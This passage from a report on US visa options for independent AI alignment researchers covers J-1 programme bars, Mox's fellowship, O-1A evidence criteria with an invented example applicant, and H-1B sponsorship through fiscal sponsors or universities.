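Anyone who finishes a Research Scholar programme must wait 24 months before starting another. This applies however short the first programme was, so a person who leaves after three months loses the rest of the five years. IUPUI's *New or Repeat Program Restrictions (Bars)* notes that people can wait out the 24 months anywhere, including in the United States in another status. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the bar doesn't stop them from coming back in a different J-1 category.

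A 12-month bar on becoming a Research Scholar applies to people who were recently in the country under most other J-1 categories. It exempts Short-Term Scholars and anyone who stayed for less than six months. Neither bar applies to a Research Scholar who transfers directly to a new sponsor without ending the programme.

These details could matter a lot after a programme like MATS. Suppose a professor at Berkeley offers a visiting position to someone who came for 12 weeks as a Research Scholar. To accept, that person must arrange a transfer before the programme ends or wait two years. A Short-Term Scholar could accept without waiting, but couldn't stay in that category for the MATS extension because the limit is six months. MATS doesn't state which category it uses, so participants may want to ask.

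### The 2026 rule on fixed stays

J-1 visitors generally have no fixed departure date. The government admits them for "duration of status", meaning as long as they remain in their programme and follow its rules. According to Berkeley Lab's guide, they can stay another 30 days after the programme ends.

The Department of Homeland Security tried to change this with a final rule, published on July 17, 2026, that would have admitted J-1 visitors and foreign students for no more than four years at a time. According to National Law Review's *DHS Publishes Final Rule Replacing Duration of Status With Fixed Admission Periods* (2026), anyone who needed longer would have had to apply to USCIS and provide biometrics such as fingerprints. The department argued that open-ended stays made it hard to monitor visitors and detect fraud, including "pay-to-stay" schemes.

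Judge F. Dennis Saylor in Boston blocked the rule on September 14, the day before it was due to take effect. According to News India Times' *Judge Blocks DHS Rule Limiting Foreign Students To Four-Year Stays* (2026), he wrote that the national security argument "borders on the absurd" because it relied on a few incidents that the rule would not have prevented. The department's general counsel replied that the judge was forcing the government to tolerate people who take one class a term and stay for decades.

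Saylor struck down the whole rule on November 16. National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026) reports that he faulted the department for not seriously considering whether it could improve SEVIS instead. He also worried about giving officials complete discretion over renewals. According to Higher Ed Dive's *DHS’ 4-year cap on student visa stays struck down by federal judge*, he thought they could use it to punish people whose research they disliked.

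The government had already appealed the September order, but the appeals court put that case on hold. As of November 18, The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026) listed a further appeal as possible. If a higher court reinstated the rule, a researcher on a one-year J-1 would probably notice only when extending the stay, because USCIS would have to approve the extension, which the sponsor now handles.

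### Mox's Global Expert Fellowship

Thibodeau wanted an organisation that would take responsibility for his visa while he raised his own money. Mox, a co-working space in San Francisco, now offers something close to that. Its Global Expert Fellowship hosts people on J-1 Researcher and Specialist visas while they do their own research or build a start-up. Mox is the host and works with several designated sponsors.

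Applicants must be experts in a relevant field, such as machine learning research or AI governance, and propose a project of six months or a year in one or two paragraphs. Once there, they must:

- work with Mox's partner organisations and founders in person at least three days in a typical week
- meet a Mox supervisor twice a month
- cover all their own costs, since Mox pays no salary or stipend
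- pay for Mox membership and meet the sponsor's requirements, including its fees

Fellows can do paid consulting if they get approval first. Mox says it can usually process qualified people quickly, in as little as one to two weeks, though it doesn't control the consulate's timetable.

The required "Resident" membership costs $780 a month, or $9,360 for a year. The sponsor's fees are extra, and Mox doesn't publish them. The researcher must also pay the government's fees and buy the health insurance that J-1 rules require. The membership alone would use about a quarter of the LTFF's average grant of $37,000. Someone who lived on $5,000 a month, as one researcher in the first section did, would need about $69,000 for the year, plus the fees and insurance, and $5,000 a month is a tight budget in San Francisco.

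Although that is a lot to pay for a desk, it is a low price for a year of legal residence near much of the field. The arrangement also suits theorists better than most jobs would, because they keep control of their research. The main limit on their independence is the three days a week they spend collaborating.

The fellowship's legal position is harder to judge. In a 2026 fundraising post, Mox wrote that it can meet the State Department's requirements for cultural exchange, which many other organisations cannot. The department decides which programmes to approve, and a co-working space is not obviously a research institution. It is somewhat reassuring that the fellowship uses established sponsors, since they risk their own designation if they place people badly.

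Mox also says that people can repeat the fellowship if it is a good fit. A Research Scholar who had completed the programme would have to wait two years to return in the same category. A Specialist could return sooner, but would again have to show that the project fitted the Specialist category.

The fellowship is still a pilot, and it depends on Mox staying open. In early 2026, Mox was spending about $130,000 a month against revenue of about $100,000, with only a few months of reserves. In March it reached its $450,000 fundraising target, which it said would guarantee the fellowship. If Mox closed, its fellows would have to find another host or leave.

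### What happens when the visa runs out

A J-1 doesn't turn into permanent residence over time. Research Scholars can stay for up to five years and Mox fellows for up to one. After that, they must qualify for another status or go home, even if they have found collaborators and a place to live.

The State Department requires J-1 visitors, like B-1 visitors, to keep a residence abroad that they don't intend to abandon. A researcher who applies for a green card halfway through a fellowship may find it harder to convince a consular officer that they meet this requirement the next time they need a J-1 visa. The requirement doesn't apply to H-1B and O-1 workers.

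A year in the Bay Area could still improve a researcher's chances of staying longer. It gives them time to build evidence for an O-1 petition by publishing and meeting people who can write credible references. But they have to find somebody to file the petition, and may have only a few months left on the J-1 by the time the evidence is ready.

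## Can an independent researcher qualify for an O-1 visa?

The O-1A is a temporary US work visa for people with extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. It has no lottery, annual cap, minimum wage or degree requirement, so it avoids many of the H-1B's problems. A researcher still has to find somebody else to file the petition, and then document that they are near the top of their field. Filing has become easier since January 2025, but providing the evidence is usually harder, because independent theorists publish much of their work where immigration officers don't expect to find scholarship.

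### Who can file the petition

Under the federal regulation, which NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(o)* reproduces, only a US employer, a US agent, or a foreign employer working through a US agent can file an O-1 petition. An O-1 worker "may not petition for himself or herself". If the job ends early for any reason other than resignation, the petitioner and the employer must pay the reasonable cost of the worker's journey home.

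The simplest petitioner is a US employer, which submits its contract with the researcher or, if the agreement is oral, a summary of the terms. A grant agreement normally doesn't meet this requirement, but the funder could offer the researcher a job instead and file as the employer. A fiscal sponsor that employs the people in its projects could also file.

A US agent can file for workers who are "traditionally self-employed" or who use agents to arrange short jobs with many employers. The law firm Berardi Immigration Law gives actors, performers and musicians as examples of self-employed workers. The regulation doesn't exclude researchers, and Wentworth described independent research as self-employment, but the field is so young that it is hard to call self-employment in it traditional.

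An agent that acts as the employer must guarantee the wage by contract, as it must for an H-1B. An agent that represents several employers needs a contract between the researcher and each employer, and a complete itinerary with the dates of every engagement and the names and addresses of the employers and venues. This could work for a theorist who has a part-time contract with a research non-profit, some paid consulting and a lecture series. A researcher with one grant and no clients has no employers to list on the itinerary.

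A grantee's most promising option is to own the legal entity that files the petition. On January 8, 2025, USCIS added a note to its guidance that a separate legal entity owned by the worker may file. According to *Updated USCIS Guidance for O Visa Petition Adjudications* (2025), an alert from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), this entity can be a corporation, a limited liability company or a similar structure. A sole proprietorship would not work, since it isn't legally separate from its owner.

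The update followed an order by President Biden to make immigration easier for experts in AI and other emerging technologies. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, but the guidance remained in effect. As of August 2026, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues policy alert updating guidance on O visas* listed no later change to the guidance.

As with the H-1B, a theorist could have funders pay their grants into such a company, but the O-1 regulation has no equivalent of the H-1B's 18-month limits on owners. The funders would have to agree to pay a company, though, and an officer may well ask whether a business with one worker and one grant is offering a real job.

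| Petitioner | Main documents | Can a personal grant supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| US employer | Contract with the researcher, description and dates of the work | Only if the funder, or an organisation it pays, hires the researcher |
| US agent acting as employer | The same, with the wage and terms in the contract | Only if the agent takes in the money and guarantees the wage |
| US agent for several employers | A contract with each employer and a full itinerary | No, because a funder is not an employer |
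| Company the researcher owns | Contract between the company and the researcher, description and dates of the work | Probably, if the funder pays the company |

The work must already exist, whoever files the petition. Berardi Immigration Law warns that nobody, however accomplished, can enter on an O-1 to look for a job. Legal Services Incorporated's *Who Can Petition for the O-1 Visa?* describes a three-year itinerary as the way to show that the worker has enough to do and isn't coming to freelance. A theorist with one year of funding would struggle to fill in years two and three. USCIS approves only the time the work needs, up to three years, so it might approve a single year.

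### The work plan and the peer opinion

Grants are more useful for the rest of the petition. It must describe an "event" with a beginning and an end, which the regulation defines broadly enough to include a scientific project or an academic year. A theorist's grant application probably already has a research plan and timetable. The petitioner can adapt these, adding dates and addresses if the researcher will work in more than one place.

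The petitioner must also include a written opinion from a US peer group or an individual expert in the field. For an alignment theorist, the expert might be a professor or a senior researcher at a non-profit. A favourable opinion should describe the researcher's achievements and duties and state whether the position needs somebody of extraordinary ability. The expert can instead write that they have no objection. USCIS doesn't have to follow the opinion.

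The advisory opinion is probably the easiest document for a well-connected theorist to get. USCIS warned in its *Instructions for Petition for Nonimmigrant Worker* (2020) that a petition without the opinion would take substantially longer.

An O-1 is less flexible than a grant once the researcher arrives. A theorist who wants paid programming work at another company generally needs that company to file its own petition, unless an agent filed the first one. The approval also ends automatically if the petitioner closes, so a researcher who petitions through their own company has to keep it running between grants.

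### The eight criteria and the final merits determination

An O-1A petition must show either a major international award, such as a Nobel Prize, or at least three of eight types of evidence. *O-1 Beneficiaries* (2025), a chapter of the USCIS policy manual that officers use, gives examples of each type.

| Criterion | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| Nationally or internationally recognised awards for excellence | Prizes from well-known institutions, some dissertation awards, some awards for conference presentations |
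| Membership of associations that require outstanding achievements | Being a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence |
| Published material about the person and their work | Articles or broadcasts in professional publications or major media |
| Judging the work of others | Reviewing papers for a journal or conference, sitting on a doctoral committee |
| Original contributions of major significance | High citation counts, detailed expert letters, software or data with significant impact |
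| Scholarly articles | Papers in professional journals or in the proceedings of recognised conferences |
| A critical or essential role at distinguished organisations | A research post at a distinguished department or company |
| High pay | Tax returns, contracts and salary surveys |

If a petition meets three criteria, the officer still weighs the whole record to decide whether the person has sustained national or international acclaim and belongs to "the small percentage who have arisen to the very top of the field". Immigration lawyers call this step the final merits determination, while USCIS calls it the totality determination in its O-1 chapter.

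Officers can consider evidence here that doesn't match any of the eight criteria. USCIS mentions publication in highly ranked journals, citation rates that are high for the field, research experience at leading universities, unsolicited invitations to speak at major conferences, and being a named researcher on a competitive US government grant. Private alignment grants aren't on the list, but it isn't exhaustive.

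The second step has become more important recently. *Your O-1 Petition Meets Three Criteria. That Is No Longer Enough*, by the immigration lawyer Steve Maggi, describes petitions that USCIS refused even though it accepted that the person met three, four or even five criteria. Maggi wants clients to prepare their cases with him, so he has some interest in making the process sound difficult, but his account matches the manual's instructions to officers. USCIS still applies the second step even though a federal court in Nebraska ruled it unlawful in a green-card case in January 2026.

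### How an invented theorist would do

Suppose a researcher named Mira has presented two papers at machine learning conference workshops, reviewed several submissions for one of those workshops, and written dozens of posts on LessWrong. She has an $80,000 grant for a year of research. She has no doctorate, but that doesn't by itself disqualify her.

Her reviewing is her safest evidence. USCIS accepts reviews of papers for scholarly conferences, but an invitation to review isn't enough, so she needs proof that she did the work. Emails from the organisers would probably be sufficient.

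Mira's workshop papers might count as scholarly articles. She doesn't have to be the first author, and nobody needs to have cited the papers. But USCIS looks for published conference presentations, and many workshops don't publish formal proceedings. Her chances are good if a recognised conference peer-reviewed and published the papers. If they are only on a workshop's website, an officer could reasonably reject them.

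She could also claim original contributions of major significance. Her theorems and definitions may well be original, but USCIS doesn't treat funding or publication alone as proof that they matter to the field. She would need citations, detailed letters from experts, or evidence that other researchers have built on her ideas. With two workshop papers, she is unlikely to meet this criterion.

Mira's $80,000 grant is weak evidence of high pay. An officer could object that it isn't payment for services, and the amount is not high for AI research in the Bay Area. Her claim might be stronger if she had earned the money in a city abroad with lower wages, because USCIS tells officers to judge pay earned abroad against local wages. A theorist earning Wentworth's $180,000 a year would have a stronger claim than Mira in either place.

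The grant would also be difficult to present as an award for excellence, because funders mostly pay for future work. Officers also look at how many people receive an award and who can compete for it, and the LTFF accepted more than a third of applications, which is not selective for a prize.

Mira has no obvious evidence for the other three criteria. Membership must be of an association that requires outstanding achievements, so a LessWrong account doesn't count. A fellowship sometimes can, but only if recognised experts chose the fellows for their past achievements, and a training programme may choose people for their promise instead. No newspaper or professional magazine has discussed her work at length, and a passing citation doesn't count as material about her. For a critical role, she must have done something important for an organisation with a distinguished reputation, though it need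 not have employed her directly.

Mira therefore probably meets one of the three criteria she needs. The second depends on how the workshops published her papers, and the third depends on what other researchers will say and document. Even if she meets all three, an officer would probably find at the final merits determination that two workshop papers and some reviewing don't place her at the very top of her field. Unless she has much more evidence, a careful lawyer would probably advise her to wait.

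The result also depends on how the petition defines Mira's field. Two workshop papers are ordinary for an AI researcher. She might rank much higher among the few people who work full-time on alignment theory, but the petition would then have to establish that alignment theory is a field and estimate how many people are in it. It would also have to show national or international acclaim, so praise from a few friends in Berkeley would not be enough, even if they were the best judges of her work.

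### Why LessWrong posts are hard to present

The most obvious criterion for Mira's forum posts is scholarly articles. USCIS says that an academic article reports original research, is normally peer-reviewed, and should generally have references. It adds that the author is often affiliated with a university or research institution. An independent researcher's LessWrong post may contain original research and many references but lack peer review and an affiliated author.

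The guidance leaves some room to argue that forum posts count as scholarly articles. Outside academia, a scholarly article should be "written for learned persons in that field", which describes a technical post on corrigibility quite well. Officers also consider the intended audience when deciding whether something is a professional publication. However, an officer who has never heard of LessWrong will see a public forum where anyone can open an account and post.

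The petitioner could instead offer the posts as comparable evidence, which can replace a criterion that doesn't readily apply to the person's occupation if it is of similar significance. The petitioner must explain why the criterion doesn't fit and why the substitute is comparable, and a detailed, credible statement can be enough. Since USCIS interprets "readily" as "easily", the petitioner doesn't have to prove that theorists never publish in journals.

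The petition has to prove more than that Mira has not published in a journal. Officers won't accept substitute evidence just because the worker can't meet a criterion that applies to the job. Some alignment theorists publish in conferences and journals, and an officer could cite them as proof that Mira could have too. Her best reply would be that people working on her problem mostly read and criticise each other's work online, supported by examples of influential results that first appeared there.

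Forum posts may be more useful as evidence of original contributions. USCIS accepts that published research may be significant if it has "provoked widespread commentary on its importance" from others in the field. Long replies from named researchers, later papers that use a definition from the post, and a university reading list that includes it could all help. Upvotes are much weaker evidence, since an officer can't tell who cast them. Somebody who posts under a pseudonym must also prove that the account is theirs.

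The National Law Review similarly says that, for AI professionals in general, original work matters most when other people depend on it and the petition documents this. A theorist could submit a letter from a laboratory explaining that its researchers designed an experiment around her theorem, along with the paper reporting the experiment, since the letter alone would be less convincing.

Researchers can obtain some of the missing evidence themselves. Mira could turn her three best posts into papers and submit them to conferences with published proceedings. She could review more often and keep the confirmations, and ask experts who have used her work, and who are not her friends, to describe exactly what they used. Maggi also recommends numbers that compare the applicant with others, such as a fellowship's acceptance rate or how the applicant's citations compare with those of people at the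 same career stage.

This takes time away from research, and some theorists chose independence partly to avoid academic publishing. It also creates a market for shortcuts. *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that immigration lawyers have warned about social media hype and services that promise to build an extraordinary profile. A purchased award or article may satisfy the wording of a criterion, but it is unlikely to impress an officer at the final merits determination.

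### What the approval rates show

USCIS approves most O-1 petitions. It denied 5.5% in fiscal year 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.9% in the first half of 2026, according to agency figures reported by Maggi. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), it approved 91.0%, according to Espinoza Jaen's *USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026*. That is much higher than the 32.2% for the EB-1A green card, which also requires extraordinary ability.

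The figures are a poor guide for alignment theorists because they combine very different people. USCIS reports the O-1 together with the O-2, which is for the support staff of artists and athletes. The O-1 itself covers singers, film directors and footballers as well as scientists. No published rate covers AI researchers, let alone those without an employer.

The rate also covers only people who filed. Petitions cost thousands of dollars, and a good lawyer will turn away a client who seems likely to lose. Suppose 100 theorists consider an O-1, 80 give up after reading the criteria or talking to a lawyer, and USCIS approves 18 of the other 20. The approval rate would be 90%, but only 18% of the people who wanted the visa would get it. Nobody knows the real numbers for alignment theory, so Mira can't infer her own chances from the 91.0%.

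Illinois Tech's *O-1A The Best U.S. Work Visa* (2026) argues that many international students are led to believe they don't qualify when they do. So the people who never file probably include some who would have succeeded, as well as weak candidates. A theorist with a stronger record than Mira's should at least pay for one consultation before ruling the visa out.

### The August 2026 policy alert

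Until recently, an officer who found a gap in a petition usually sent a request for evidence (RFE), which gave the petitioner a chance to fill it. Espinoza Jaen's *How Many O‑1 Visas Are Issued Per Year?* counts 23,417 decisions on O petitions between October 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 5,678 (24.2%) involved an RFE, and USCIS approved 66.8% of those.

USCIS approved 21,321 O petitions during those nine months, including nearly 3,800 after a request for evidence (RFE). By subtraction, it approved almost 99% of the petitions that did not receive an RFE, and roughly nine in ten denials followed an RFE.

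On August 5, 2026, the agency made that second chance less certain. In *Evidence, Requests for Evidence, and Notices of Intent to Deny* (2026), USCIS restored officers' full discretion to deny a petition that lacks required initial evidence without asking for it first. The alert covers all kinds of immigration requests and applies to petitions that were already pending. Its other changes make a request harder to answer:

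- Twelve weeks is now the maximum time for a reply, where officers used to give it as standard.
- People outside the United States no longer get 14 extra days for the post. Everyone who receives a notice by mail gets three.
- USCIS treats a partial reply as a request for a decision, so the petitioner can't send some documents now and the rest later.

The agency argues that the old policy encouraged people to file incomplete or frivolous requests and correct them later. It says this raised costs for everyone and gave those filers an unfair advantage over people who waited until their evidence was ready. The complaint is reasonable for placeholder filings, but the change is harsher on a first-time petitioner, such as a theorist's own company, that leaves out the peer opinion by mistake.

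Maggi interprets the alert more broadly, as permission to deny outright whenever a petition fails to establish eligibility. The alert itself focuses on missing initial evidence. Under it, a notice of intent to deny may be appropriate when the documents are all there but don't prove the case. Mira's problem would be weak evidence more than missing evidence, so she might still get a warning, but she shouldn't rely on one. If officers had denied every O petition that drew an RFE in those nine months, the approval rate would have been about 75% instead of 91%. That is a worst case, since many officers will presumably keep sending RFEs.

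The alert also says that the new guidance clarifies how much weight affidavits (sworn statements) carry when a petitioner submits them in place of primary or secondary evidence. Maggi describes this as a demotion to "tertiary evidence", a phrase the alert doesn't use, and expects it to hurt petitions that depend on expert letters.

He is probably right about petitions that contain little besides letters. A letter that says Mira's posts transformed the study of corrigibility, without supporting documents, looks like a substitute for evidence. But letters should remain useful for explaining documents already in the file. The O-1 regulation expressly provides for statements from recognised experts if they describe the person's achievements in factual terms, and the O-1 chapter says that detailed letters can give valuable context.

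### Costs and waiting times

USCIS takes about 14.5 months to complete 80% of O petitions, according to Espinoza Jaen. But a petitioner can't file more than a year before the work starts. Without faster processing, even a petition filed on the first possible day may not be decided before the work starts, and a one-year grant could run out before the visa arrives.

For an extra $2,965, premium processing requires USCIS to act within 15 business days. That action can be a request for evidence (RFE), in which case a new 15-business-day period starts when USCIS receives the reply. Premium processing is close to essential for somebody on a short grant. The petitioner must also pay the ordinary filing fee and usually a lawyer.

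Total costs vary a lot, and the public examples are anecdotal. In *The best $6,160 I ever spent* (2019), Karen Ho described paying that sum as a journalist who had to prove extraordinary ability. TBPN Digest's *Extraordinary is streamlining the O-1 visa process* (2025) reports that a young founder from Toronto spent eight months and more than $10,000 on an O-1. The founder then started a company that sells help with visa petitions, so the story also advertises that company.

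A bill of $10,000 would use an eighth of Mira's grant. A researcher who files through their own company must also pay to set it up and run it. Researchers get none of this money back if USCIS denies the petition, so a funder may do more good by first paying for an honest assessment.

### People who have tried

No independent alignment theorist seems to have published an account of applying for an O-1. Few may have tried, or those who succeeded may have seen no reason to write about it.

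The closest example from AI safety is Jason Hausenloy, a policy lead at the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Lighthouse, a firm that handles visa petitions, displays a testimonial in which he says it got his O-1 approved. His case shows that AI safety work can support an O-1, but he works on policy and has an employer, so it doesn't show that a theorist on a grant can get one.

Nintil's *US immigration*, a first-hand account on a personal blog, is more encouraging about unusual records. The blogger's petition included talks on data science at Imperial College London and publications, found through Google Scholar, that cited the blogger's work. The blogger expected the first attempt to fail but got the visa, and advises gathering as much evidence as possible and letting the lawyer choose what to use. However, the account predates the 2026 changes, and Maggi warns that petitions USCIS would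 have approved in 2024 are now failing.

LessWrong readers have disagreed about how many of them could qualify. In *davekasten's Shortform*, one commenter wrote that most people reading the thread would be eligible and offered to put them in touch with lawyers and letter writers. After other readers downvoted the comment, the commenter replaced it with a more cautious version about people with strong evidence such as publications, awards and press coverage. Another commenter pointed out that many H-1B workers are engineers, while the O-1 criteria favour researchers. The cautious version fits the guidance better, because an officer needs documents that prove an applicant's ability.

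### Staying longer

An O-1 has no fixed limit on renewals. USCIS gives up to one more year to finish the same project and up to three years for a new one. According to AILA, a different phase of the same research can count as new, so a theorist who has proved a result and now wants to test it might get up to three years.

The petitioner still has to show that there is work to do. Renewals may also become harder to get. Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions* reports that USCIS wants to scrap a regulation that tells officers to defer to earlier approvals when they consider extensions. If USCIS does so, a researcher might have to prove the whole case again at every renewal.

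The O-1 suits people who hope to settle in the United States better than the J-1 does. O-1 holders can apply for a green card from within the country, and USCIS can't refuse them an O-1 or an extension for doing so. Their spouse and children can come too, but can't work without separate permission, so a couple may have to live on one grant.

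## Can a fiscal sponsor or university act as the employer?

A researcher who has a grant but no employer may be able to use the grant to fund a job at a fiscal sponsor or university. The organisation receives the money, hires the researcher and pays their salary from it. It can petition for an H-1B or an O-1 like any other US employer. US law allows this, but the organisation has to be a real employer and the grant has to cover the cost.

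### Two forms of fiscal sponsorship

The lawyer Gregory Colvin described six models of fiscal sponsorship in a standard book on the subject. Charities mostly use two of them, according to the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' guide *Models of Fiscal Sponsorship*.

In comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A, the project becomes a programme of the charity and has no separate legal existence. The charity pays the project's bills and takes on its liabilities. According to *The Models*, a summary of Colvin's categories, paid project staff are generally the charity's employees.

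In a pre-approved grant relationship, or Model C, the project stays legally separate from the charity. The charity receives donations, passes them on as grants and checks that the project spends them as agreed. A researcher funded this way is still self-employed, or works for their own company, so the charity has no job to list in a visa petition. The less common Model B has the same problem, because the charity hires the project as an independent contractor.

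Researchers therefore need to know which kind of sponsor they have. Someone who sought out a charity only to receive money from a donor-advised fund may well be under Model C and still have no employer.

Under either model, a sponsor must do more than lend its name. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that a charity can lose its tax-exempt status if it supervises a project poorly and the project spends money on non-charitable purposes. A careful sponsor will already be monitoring budgets and approving expenses, which helps show that the relationship is real. But this financial oversight doesn't establish that the sponsor has an employer's right to direct the work itself.

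### From a grant to a petition

Under Model A, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher and the charity sign a sponsorship agreement, and the funder pays the grant to the charity. The money now belongs to the charity, which must use it for the project.
2. The charity deducts its fee, writes a job description and offers the researcher an employment contract.
3. For an H-1B, the charity promises the required wage in a labor condition application and waits for the Department of Labor to certify it.
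4. The charity petitions USCIS, after winning a place in the lottery if it isn't cap-exempt. Under the regulation in NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(h)*, it can file at most six months before it needs the researcher.
5. Once USCIS approves the petition and the researcher has the right status, the charity puts them on its payroll.

An O-1 petition skips the wage application and the lottery, but the researcher must meet its much higher standard of achievement.

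Suppose a theorist has a one-year grant of $120,000. The sponsor charges 5–10% of it. The other costs below are assumptions, except for the employer's 7.65% Social Security and Medicare tax.

| | 5% fee | 10% fee |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Lawyer and government filing fees | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Health insurance and other benefits | $9,000 | $9,000 |
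| Employer's payroll taxes | $6,964 | $6,538 |
| Salary before the researcher's own taxes | $91,036 | $85,462 |

Roughly a quarter of the grant does not go to the researcher's salary. Some of that covers expenses a self-employed person would also have, such as health insurance. Legal costs are extra and recur with every extension.

The required wage can make the money harder to raise. If it were $110,000 for this job, the theorist would need a grant of about $141,500 with a 5% fee or $149,400 with a 10% fee. The Transformative AI Fund expects its grants to stay below $150,000, so either amount would just fit, but both are about four times the LTFF's old average grant.

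The Department of Labor has proposed raising prevailing wages, which would increase these amounts. It argues in *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (Federal Register, 2026) that higher levels would stop employers from replacing Americans with cheaper foreign workers. The proposal is probably not aimed at a charity that pays a theorist from a grant, but the same wage levels would apply to it.

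According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, sponsors typically charge a project's fund for legal advice and filings made specifically for that project. An H-1B worker may not pay the petition fee, whether directly or by reimbursing it from their own savings. Under Model A, however, the project's fund is the charity's money, so charging the fee to the fund is probably acceptable if the researcher still gets the required wage.

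### What AI safety sponsors offer

Ashgro is the closest match for an independent theorist. It is a US charity that sponsors AI safety projects under Model A and hires each project lead as an employee. Its fee is typically 5–10% of a project's revenue, depending on size and complexity. It cites an independent technical AI safety researcher with a grant as an example of a strong candidate.

Ashgro's FAQ doesn't mention visas. Ashgro does say it can work with projects in most countries, so a researcher in Montreal might be able to use it without moving. That would let the researcher receive grants from American charities, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to work in Berkeley.

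Convergence Analysis does its own research on AI safety and governance and hosts a handful of outside teams (past and present ones include Modeling Cooperation and Technologies for Pandemic Defense). Convergence holds the teams' money, provides contracts and enables them to pay salaries. A contract can be for employment or freelance work, so an applicant should ask which kind they would get and whether Convergence would file a petition.

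Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, has sponsored several small AI safety organisations through its Special Projects team. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, said that under Model A the fiscal sponsor typically also sponsors any work visas. This describes the model in general, so a researcher would still have to ask whether Rethink Priorities itself would file a petition. Sponsors of this kind often charge 6–10% of income, and more if the project also wants help with recruitment or finance.

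Newer funding arrangements don't clearly provide an employer sponsor. The company attached to Lightcone Commons, for example, can sign a grant contract for a recipient that isn't a charity, but doing so doesn't make it the researcher's employer.

Before accepting a sponsor's terms, a researcher should therefore ask whether it would hire them as an employee in the United States, whether it has filed H-1B or O-1 petitions before, and whether it claims to be cap-exempt.

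With an employer, a Canadian like Thibodeau could also qualify for TN status, which is only for Canadians and Mexicans in listed professions. TN status has no lottery, so a willing Model A sponsor might be enough if the job fits one of those professions.

### The cap exemption for research non-profits

A cap-exempt sponsor can petition at any time of year and avoid both the lottery and the proposed $103,265 fee. If the government wins its appeals over the older $100,000 fee, a small charity hiring from abroad might still have to pay it.

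The employer has to qualify, whatever the employee does. A lawyer at a qualifying charity can be exempt, but a full-time theorist gets no exemption if the charity isn't a research organisation.

Until January 2025, a non-profit had to be "primarily engaged" in research to qualify for the cap exemption. USCIS applied that test strictly to Open Society, a large foundation that both does research and makes grants. In 2019, Open Society petitioned for an associate general counsel, and USCIS refused. The dispute led to *Open Society Institute v. U.S. Citizenship & Immigration Services* (2021) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Open Society said USCIS had approved a dozen of its cap-exempt petitions in 2018 without questioning its status.

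The agency interpreted "primarily engaged" as "directly and principally engaged" and concluded that Open Society's main activity was making grants. It found the foundation's evidence of research too thin:

- The public health programme submitted six reports from a ten-year period, written by five employees.
- Lists of dozens of research projects didn't show how many people worked on them or for how long.
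- Tax forms gave annual operating costs of $186 million but not the share spent on research.
- On the petition form, Open Society had classified itself as a social advocacy organisation.

The court upheld the refusal. Earlier approvals did not bind USCIS, so a sponsor that has obtained a cap-exempt H-1B before can't be certain of getting another.

The Department of Homeland Security relaxed the test on January 17, 2025. Research now only has to be a "fundamental activity" of the non-profit, which may have a different primary mission. Open Society would have a better case today, though it would presumably still need to document its research properly.

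Whether a small fiscal sponsor qualifies probably also depends on the type of sponsorship. Under Model A, the projects are legally the charity's own programmes and its employees carry out the research, so a charity that mostly hosts alignment researchers can plausibly argue that it conducts research. That argument seems weaker under Model C, where the charity funds other people's research, because USCIS gave little weight to a report that Open Society had paid an outsider to write.

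An officer could still object that a sponsor like Ashgro is an administrative service. Convergence and Rethink Priorities have their own research programmes, so their case looks stronger. Any of these sponsors would want to show how many employees do research, what share of the budget pays for it and which publications their staff wrote. Alignment theory should be easy to classify as research, because the regulations cover both applied research and basic research, which they define as seeking a fuller understanding of a subject "without specific applications in mind".

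This advantage may not last. Chadha reported in *H-1B shake-up* that the White House received a proposed rule on August 24, 2026, that would revise who qualifies for cap exemptions. It would also increase oversight of workers placed with third parties and of employers that have broken H-1B rules. According to Financial Express' *First a $103K H-1B fee, now this*, the government would release the details only after the White House review, and the public would then have 30 or 60 days to comment. The department hadn't said which organisations would lose the exemption. If it went back to something like the old test, sponsors whose main business is hosting projects would be among the most likely to lose it.

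A researcher could instead found a non-profit that does only alignment research, which would fit the "fundamental activity" test better than a general sponsor. But the non-profit would need a board with real authority over the researcher, its only employee, or USCIS might doubt that the job was genuine. The IRS's short application for charitable status is also meant for organisations that expect no more than $50,000 a year in income, which is unlikely to cover the required wage in California.

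### Universities as employers and partners

Universities are the safest cap-exempt employers, since they qualify without having to prove how much research they do. In principle, a university could do what Thibodeau hoped for by accepting his grant as funding for a research project and employing him on it. But a professor or department would have to want him, and the university would probably deduct overheads from the grant.

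The grant can sometimes also pay for the visa. The University of Rochester allows departments to charge the cost of an H-1B or O-1 to a research grant for a new recruit, but not for an extension. If the person works on several projects, the university splits the cost among the projects in the same proportions as the person's pay. Funders have their own rules, so it is best to include visa costs in the grant budget from the start.

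A non-profit can also become cap-exempt by affiliating with a university. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, describes two main requirements. The non-profit must have a formal written agreement with the university, and supporting the university's research or teaching must be a fundamental activity of the non-profit. The agreement could be a memorandum of understanding or a contract for placing interns, as long as both sides benefit.

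A small sponsor might agree with a university laboratory to run an alignment seminar and supervise students together. That is a lot of work for one visa, but a single agreement could support many petitions. The agreement has to describe a working relationship, since an officer can ask what the two organisations do together. The proposed rule could affect this route too, and a law firm quoted by Chadha has advised employers that rely on affiliations to check their paperwork.

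The third possibility is that the sponsor doesn't qualify for the exemption, but the researcher works largely for an organisation that does. Since January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security has exempted workers who spend at least half their time on essential work that advances a fundamental purpose of a university or other qualifying organisation. They can do that work remotely within the United States, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

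For a theorist, this could mean spending three days a week on a professor's project and two on their own research, with the fiscal sponsor paying the whole salary. The professor would have to confirm in a letter that the work was essential to the university's research. An occasional co-author would struggle to get this letter, but someone who already spends most of the week on a joint project might not have to change much.

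### Supervision and liability

A personal grant usually lets its holder change direction, move to another city or take on other work. An H-1B job is much less flexible, even with a friendly employer.

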